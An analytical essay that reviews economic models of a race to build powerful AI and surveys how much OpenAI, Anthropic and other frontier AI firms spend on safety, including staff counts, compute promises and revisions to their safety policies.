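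Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

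In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. They call e, the gap between winning and losing, "enmity", but it can equally represent money.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ µ. Finishing ahead of a rival is worth e × s, because the gap matters only if the AI works. But the team has also added 0.01 to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

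(e × s) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and both µ and e equal 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases with µ = 1.

| Gap between winning and losing (e) | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
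| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.96 | 48% | 65% | 79% |

The top row matches the hypothetical shared market described earlier, where the runner-up was worth 80 percent as much as the leader, so e is 0.2. The bottom row matches the hypothetical winner-take-all market, where the runner-up was worth about 4 percent as much. Teams have a reason to take risks only in the winner-take-all market.

Investors' tolerance for losses affects how many teams can compete, although the model does not include investors. In the bottom row, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 48 to 65 percent.

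Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model in which the least careful player determines the chance of catastrophe. Any more careful player could loosen its restrictions to match and improve its odds of winning without adding danger, so every player ends up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. In this model, even a firm with plenty of money has no reason to be more careful than its least careful rival.

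The pressure to loosen restrictions a little further is proportional to

(N − 1) ÷ N² × π ÷ (1 + π ÷ N)

where N is the number of players and π is the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, the pressure is 0.100 with two players and 0.073 with five. Polborn concludes that two players are the most dangerous number, because in a larger field a small step is less likely to decide who wins.

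That conclusion holds only if the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 3, the pressure rises from 0.300 with two players to 0.333 with three. Shareholders probably have a high π, because they can't lose more than their shares, and those shares would be nearly worthless anyway if the firm lost a winner-take-all race.

### Three firms and a shared danger

The three firms in Gan's model devote a fixed 5 percent of their compute to safety and choose how much of the rest goes to capability research. Each firm's compute doubles every six months, so a firm that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes only about four months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18.

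At any moment, the hazard, or monthly risk of catastrophe, is:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of the current capability, and k is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the constant of about 2.718. Each year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by 0.36, so a hazard that would have been 5 percent a month falls to 1.8 percent.

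A delay gives firms more time to learn before each new step, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. At the racing pace, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure. If safety research taught firms nothing, delay would only increase the hazard. Funding that lets a firm delay therefore reduces danger only if the firm uses the time to learn.

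A firm accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough to clear a "hurdle", which depends on what the firm would gain by finishing a month earlier. Gan's investors discount future money by 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, so getting profits a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent. Finishing a month earlier also multiplies the firm's odds of beating any one rival by about 1.08. The prize for winning makes up half of the value at stake, so the better odds are worth about 2.5 percent, which brings the total gain to about 2.75 percent.

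A catastrophe would hit all three firms, so each bears only a third of the harm that its own speed threatens. The reduction in hazard must therefore be three times as large as the firm's gain before the firm will wait:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month

In this formula, r is the discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. Discounting adds 0.25 points to the hurdle, the firms' disregard for harm to each other adds 0.50, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

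A rule that sets the same research share for all three firms faces a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because no firm gains on another and the rule accounts for all the harm. The table below compares the outcomes.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each firm bears all the harm from its speed | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
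| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 percent research share. In surveys, AI researchers give much lower chances of catastrophe, with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

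The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each firm already bears all the harm from its speed, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. Each problem makes the other worse, so neither percentage measures the contest's importance on its own.

One careful firm achieves little in this model. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. More safety spending helps, but firms respond to the lower danger by doing more capability research. When every firm raises its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, capability research rises to 75 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent.

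### How much patience changes the pace

Patient investors seem to make little difference in Gan's results. If investors did not mind waiting at all, the hurdle would fall only from 8.25 to 7.5 percent a month. Judging by the cases Gan reports, the firms would use about 35 percent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 70 percent instead of 75.

But Gan assumes very patient investors, who want only 3 percent a year. People who finance AI firms usually want far more, and the valuations discussed earlier used discount rates of 12 and 20 percent. A higher rate explains more of the firms' speed, so the contest accounts for less of it. The table keeps the hurdle at 8.25 percent and divides it again for each rate. The last column interpolates between Gan's cases to estimate the chance of catastrophe if these investors stopped minding the wait.

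| Annual return investors want | Discounting and shared harm | Contest | Chance of catastrophe with fully patient investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.75 | 7.5 | about 70% |
| 12% | 3.0 | 5.25 | about 55% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.25 | about 38% |

If investors want a return of 20 percent a year, making them patient would cut the chance of catastrophe by about half, even if firms still competed to win. The claim that patience hardly matters depends on assuming a low discount rate.

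How much impatience affects the pace also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. Discounting and shared harm account for 0.75 points of that, even at a 3 percent annual discount rate. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 percent, these two factors alone would make firms race at least as fast as Gan assumes. Someone who accepts the researchers' lower risk estimates should therefore think that impatience matters more to the pace, though they also have less reason to want firms to slow down.

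The discount rate measures only how much investors mind waiting for the prize. Investors' tolerance for losses also keeps firms in business. If investors abandoned one of the three firms in Gan's model, the other two would take almost 28 months to finish the race, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. With four firms, the race would take less than 15 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of firms. Gan still finds that more firms mean more risk if each firm adds its own danger.

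Investor patience has two opposite effects in this model. Each firm moves more slowly when its investors don't mind waiting for the prize, but the race speeds up when investors keep a weaker third firm in business. At a 3 percent discount rate, keeping the third firm in business raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, whereas full patience about the prize lowers it by only about 5.

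*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce money or compute between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number.

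Below that number, firms expect to benefit from AGI, and extra resources can make it safer. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out. They have little left to protect, which is presumably why extra resources make the outcome more dangerous above that number.

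Investors who tolerate long losses could therefore improve safety in an industry with few firms, but they may also keep so many firms in business that safety gets worse. Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. It's hard to say whether today's industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, since the answer depends on how much each firm would gain from AGI and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

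### Whether firms can wait for each other

In Gan's model, each firm chooses a research share once and keeps it, so no firm can reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own model improves and falls at rate β as its rival's improves. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible development speed, and danger arises only when the leading model gets ahead of safety knowledge.

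If the hazard is constant beyond that point, level firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown when it is below (1 − g) × (α − β). When it is above (1 − g) × α, they can keep pace with safety knowledge, and permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these two limits, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between those limits, each dollar of current annual profit is worth $0.40 to each firm if both keep pace with safety and about $0.345 if both race, so both would gain 16 percent by slowing down together. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while the other races, the leader gets about $0.340, slightly less than it would by racing. Both firms can afford to wait, so each needs only good reason to believe that the other will wait too.

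In this model, patient firms can slow down together more easily if the danger keeps growing during the race, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the danger stays constant once firms pass the safe level, patience doesn't change which outcomes are possible.

A higher β means that a firm loses more when its rival advances. With a constant hazard, this lowers the first limit and makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, because firms that advance together cancel out much of each other's gains and so give up less by slowing down together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bigger gap between winning and losing only increases the danger, because teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other.

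The same difference explains why the two models lead to opposite conclusions about secrecy. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues find that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if teams learn everyone's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that a joint slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide their new AI models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's account seems more realistic for frontier AI firms, which release new AI models every few months and can adjust their plans.

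*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is more pessimistic and argues that neither patience nor fear would stop a race to AGI. Suppose the first firm to deploy wins $100 billion and the second wins nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm $500 billion, or $50 billion on average. A firm can then expect to gain $50 billion by going first and lose $50 billion by going second. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it could expect to lose $400 billion by going first and $500 billion by going second. Going first always leaves the firm $100 billion better off, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

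The argument works only if the rival would deploy something equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10 to 9 percent if the firm waited. Then the firm should wait if a catastrophe would cost it more than $10 trillion, because one percent of that is $100 billion, the value of the prize. No AI firm is worth that much, so shareholders who care only about the value of their shares would still want it to go first. Its managers and investors could decide differently if they also feared for their own lives.

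### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately gave them more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

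Under the rules, a player benefits from copying a rival. The table shows the average total points for a player who makes the same choice in every round of a nine-round game, which is the expected length.

| Maximum chance of losing everything | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
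| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by developing safely if it expects its rival to be safe, and unsafely if it expects its rival to be unsafe. Both players do much better if both are safe, as in the middle case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The results did not support the experimenters' predictions that players would behave more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round.

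The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors than to the idea that a firm becomes careless when it falls behind.

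The experiment also did not vary the size of the prize, which was always 100 points, or the number of competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the same game and a version with three to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the number of players grew. But the models could lose track of the race even when they recalled the rules, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

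### Customers who pay for safer models

In all these models, safety slows a firm down and brings in no sales. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, it does earn money, because business customers pay more for a safer model. One such customer might be an airline whose chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice about refunds. Its cost of using the model is

cost = a + b ÷ n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive mistakes are, n is the amount of safety training data, and β is how quickly extra data reduces mistakes.

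Suppose mistakes cost an airline $100 million a year and β is 0.5, so four times as much safety data would halve that cost, saving $50 million. If the airline and the AI firm split the saving equally when they negotiate a price, the AI firm earns $25 million more. The AI firm will then pay for the data if the data costs $20 million but not if it costs $30 million, even though the two companies together would gain $20 million at the higher cost. An AI firm may therefore spend too little on safety even when its customers care about it.

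The airline can also pay for extra safety training itself. If this reduces its costs, it can take business from other airlines, which then have the same reason to invest. Competition among customers generally makes products safer by leading them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes. It also includes only one AI firm, so it cannot show whether customers' demand for safety would outweigh the pressure to race if several firms competed.

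Customers could also slow the race by paying for compute that would otherwise go to research. If a firm in Gan's model cut its research share from 50 to 25 percent, it would have 70 percent of its compute for customers instead of 45, or 56 percent more capacity to sell. Investors who want profits soon might welcome this, while investors who accept losses to win the prize would rather use the compute for research. Impatient investors therefore make a firm race if they are in a hurry for the prize, but may slow it down if they are in a hurry for profits.

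A single firm that sold more of its compute instead of using it to develop new models would soon have only outdated models to sell. If investors lost patience with losses at every frontier firm at once, each could sell more of its compute without falling behind its competitors. But Google and Meta could use the profits of their other businesses to keep developing new models after investors had stopped funding the rest.

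## How much frontier AI firms spend on safety

Gan assumes that each firm devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, but outsiders cannot check this because no frontier AI firm is known to publish a full safety budget. The prospectuses that SpaceX and Anthropic issued in 2026 do not appear to include one, although Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Under American accounting rules, listed companies must report their research and development costs, but not how much they spent on safety.

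Epoch AI's cost breakdowns for Anthropic and two Chinese firms, Minimax and Z.ai, also have no category for safety. They divide costs into compute for research, compute for customers, staff and everything else, even though the Chinese figures come from detailed documents that the firms published for their stock market listings in January 2026.

SpaceX disclosed that by December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints that xAI's chatbot Grok had created sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. This money would pay for harm that has allegedly already happened, so it does not count as safety spending, and a firm that spent less on prevention might well have to set aside more.

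Firms also have reasons to describe their safety work differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety so that investors will see it as a fairly normal business. Anthropic might stress those costs to a regulator or to a researcher it hopes to hire.

### Work that is both safety and product quality

Even a firm that wanted to publish a safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include, because some spending serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users never intended, but also more useful and easier to sell. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them from criminals and from competitors, who would otherwise get for free what the firm spent billions to make.

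Suppose a firm has 1,000 researchers and engineers. Thirty study how advanced models might deceive people or escape their control, 20 test new models for dangerous abilities, 60 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 40 guard the model weights. The firm could say that 5 percent of its technical staff work on safety if it counts only the first two groups, 11 percent if it adds the third, or 15 percent if it counts all four.

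One could instead estimate what a firm that cared only about profit would spend on safety, and count only spending above that amount. This measure comes closest to what the firm gives up for other people, but nobody can observe it directly. It also leaves out work that protects the public well and pays for itself, such as the air brakes that railways installed before the law required them.

Some safety spending is hidden in the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running models in 2025. If it had checked every request with its early system, which needed 23.7 percent more compute, about $520 million of that total would have gone on safety, but its accounts would not have listed that amount separately.

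### Counting staff

The most widely quoted estimate of safety staff comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4 percent of the four firms' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

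Olson calls the estimate rough, and Mentat objects that it does not define safety work. The estimate would miss an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. The total of 11,000 employees also includes sales, legal and administrative staff. If only half of the employees were researchers and engineers, the safety staff would equal nearly 7 percent of that half. Because Anthropic's models now do a growing part of its research, the number of people assigned to a problem is a less reliable measure of how much work gets done than it used to be.

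The figure of two or three people for xAI is harder to attribute to differences in definition, because its safety team would be small under any reasonable one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades firms' safety practices, also reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### Counting published research

Another approach is to count what the firms publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, then estimated how each firm's share of safety work changed over time. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

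The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company's product teams might simply have begun to publish more. Readers pointed out that Finke's count missed posts that Anthropic puts only on a separate blog for alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the goals people intend. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main AI models, which lowers its safety share.

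The most serious objection was that firms rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a firm completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 10 percent of its work but 40 percent of its publications. If the firm does the same work the next year but publishes only 2 capability projects, safety's share of its publications rises to 80 percent. OpenAI's rising share could therefore reflect more safety research or more secrecy about other research.

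### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

The share of compute a firm gives to safety would show more than a staff count or a list of papers, because every group in a frontier AI firm wants more chips and managers have to choose which groups get them. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team and said the team would get 20 percent of the compute the company had secured up to then. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, was given four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Shapira argued in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company should stop development rather than rely on such a team.

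The team never received the promised compute, according to people familiar with its work (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz, drawing on the same reporting, says OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Both investigations appear to rely on insiders, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute these accounts.

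The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never established whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, the team would have been due 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. If its total had then grown to 200 units by the following year, a share of 1 to 2 percent would have given the team 2 to 4 units, too few on either reading.

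Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk. If the total had reached 1,000 units in the fourth year, OpenAI could have met the less generous reading of the promise by giving the team 5 units, or 0.5 percent.

OpenAI had patient backers at the time. Microsoft had reportedly committed about $10 billion to it in January 2023, six months before the announcement. That money bought a great deal of compute, but OpenAI also had a popular new product to run and larger models to train, so it apparently had little to spare, at least for this team.

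Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved their team and moved its work into the company's wider research efforts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a possible benefit in the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt it. Safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model may have more influence on it than a separate team would. But without a separate team, outsiders can no longer tell whether the number of safety researchers or their compute is shrinking.

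At least eight more safety researchers had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, so the industry did not lose their work. Olson's estimate of 200 safety staff at OpenAI less than two years later suggests that the company hired quickly, that the two counts cover different kinds of work, or both. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the *New Yorker* that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which could include a very wide range of work.

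### A fixed budget at a growing firm

At a firm growing as fast as Anthropic, a safety budget fixed in dollars could quickly shrink as a share of spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Its costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $15.5 billion, or $62 billion at an annual rate, excluding the charge for matching staff donations. The table assumes that a firm with Anthropic's spending devoted 5 percent of it to safety in 2025, but Anthropic's real share is unknown.

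| | 2025 | Annual rate, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $62 billion |
| Safety, if the budget stays the same | $485 million (5%) | $485 million (0.8%) |
| Safety, if the budget doubles | $485 million (5%) | $970 million (1.6%) |
| Safety, if it keeps its share | $485 million (5%) | $3.1 billion (5%) |

Much of the extra spending pays for serving more customers, which does not by itself create a more dangerous model. Comparing safety spending with research spending avoids that problem and gives a much higher percentage. The $485 million is 5 percent of the firm's total spending in 2025, but equals 12 percent of the $4.1 billion it spent on training models.

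Anthropic could easily afford the $3.1 billion in the last row, which is less than 2 percent of the cash it has held since its listing. Hiring enough good researchers, or taking the chips from other teams, would probably be harder than finding the money.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine firms on evidence available by June 3, 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, harm already done and plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. In the area covering catastrophic risks from advanced AI, no firm scored above a D+.

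These grades measure what firms do and disclose, which need not cost much. Publishing a whistleblower policy, for example, costs almost nothing. Technical safety research, which takes staff and compute, is a single indicator, and so is whether a firm endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Firms also get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and their answers are used as evidence for other grades. The five firms that answered it took the top five places, which may mean that they are more careful than the others or only that they are more forthcoming.

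Tests of finished models don't depend on what firms disclose. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. But good behaviour is a poor guide to safety spending, since a firm can copy methods that a rival paid to develop and published.

### Does patient funding go with more safety effort?

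The table shows each firm's index score next to its main source of money in the first half of 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Firm | Main source of funding | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Profitable parent | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Its own profits, under a controlling founder | 1.32 | D+ | D |
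| xAI | SpaceX, under a controlling founder | 0.65 | F | D |

A firm's source of funding hardly helps to predict its safety score. Google DeepMind scores slightly lower than Anthropic and OpenAI, although it should score higher if secure funding led to more safety effort, since it never has to persuade a new investor to cover its losses. The French firm Mistral, which also depends on outside investors, came last of all nine firms with 0.33, while Alibaba Cloud, which has a profitable parent, scored 0.87. With these two included, the three firms backed by outside investors average 1.76, and the three that rely on established businesses average 1.40. That gap of 0.36 is small compared with the 2.33 points between Anthropic and Mistral.

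The index shows even less about the effect of public shareholders. Z.ai, which listed in January 2026, scored 0.88, but the experts used evidence from before SpaceX and Anthropic listed. The effect of public ownership on those two firms' safety work will take longer to appear.

A controlling founder can ignore impatient shareholders, and may use that freedom for safety or for speed. Elon Musk's shares let him choose a majority of SpaceX's board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, yet xAI had almost no safety staff and is the lowest-scoring firm in the table. Its grade fell from D to F in the period when SpaceX, a richer owner, bought it. Funding may have had nothing to do with the fall, because the Grok images caused a scandal in the same months and the institute had added an indicator for safety incidents. The founders of Anthropic, the highest-scoring firm, now have similar power, with 50.1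 percent of the votes on matters other than the directors chosen by an independent trust, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Changes within a firm should be more informative than differences between firms, because a firm's founders and culture stay roughly the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both raised far more money in 2025 than in 2023. By Finke's count, safety's share of published research fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI over those years. That measure is unreliable, but if it is roughly right, the two firms' emphasis on safety moved in opposite directions while their funding grew similarly.

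Anthropic's lead over the others may also have little to do with its investors' patience. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and they attracted staff and some early backers who agreed, so the commitment to safety may have preceded the funding and helped attract it. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, which may pay more for a reliable model.

All five firms in the table had funders willing to accept large losses on AI, so comparing them cannot show what a frontier firm would do with impatient funders. Patient funding alone does not ensure a large safety effort, since xAI had plenty of money but only two or three people working on safety. The firms also faced the same competition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them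 citing what their rivals might do.

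## What AI firms did when safety cost them time or revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2025 and 2026 that show how they act when caution means delay or lost revenue. In most cases, outsiders can tell roughly what the firm gave up, or refused to give up, and how it stood against its rivals. Motives are harder to establish, because firms choose which reasons to publish and investors usually give their advice in private.

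### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company gave its staff and outside testers only days to examine some models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released on April 16. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

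OpenAI's lead was shrinking at the time. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model in January, and Google released a strong model in March. In response to DeepSeek, Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but he never said that it would shorten its tests to do so.

OpenAI could have paid for a few more months of testing. On March 31 it had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, then the largest ever for a private company. SoftBank, which led the round, could cut its contribution if OpenAI failed to change its corporate structure in time, but no known condition of the funding concerned release dates. This case therefore counts against the slack hypothesis. It would directly support the race hypothesis only if investors had asked for speed, and there is no public evidence that they did.

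### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. The main abilities concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

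OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

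This reasoning works for a single decision but causes trouble when several firms use it. Suppose a model without safeguards creates a 5 percent chance that criminals cause a disaster within a year. A second such model might add only half a percentage point, because most of those criminals could already use the first. A third would add even less. Each later firm can truthfully claim that it added little risk, although none would have been willing to create the 5 percent risk itself. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the rival slows this decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it, because a firm can keep that promise by being only slightly more careful than the worst firm.

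Anthropic had adopted a similar exception earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

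In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. The safeguards added expense because they included extra models to screen requests. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the level's requirements for protection against theft so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

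In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. The third version of its safety policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

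Competition is therefore the documented reason for the change. A shortage of money can't explain it, because Anthropic had announced $30 billion in new funding less than two weeks earlier.

Both firms' policies now make it easier for a firm that has fallen behind to relax its safety requirements than for the firm with the most capable model. The leading firm usually has to keep its requirements because it can't point to a rival's unprotected system.

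### The Pentagon and Claude Mythos Preview

The same week it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk, as Nolan recounts.

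The contract in dispute was worth at most $200 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude as well. Anthropic executives told a court in March that the dispute could cost it billions in revenue that year. The Pentagon had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the firm knew it was taking a large risk. Amodei's public reasons at the time were that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

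The refusal also helped Anthropic, as Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, and in October it was still warning investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their own systems first. The free use was equal to about 3 percent of Anthropic's marketing spending in the first half of 2026, which Garfinkle puts at more than $3 billion. The larger cost was the revenue Anthropic gave up from other customers who would have paid for the model.

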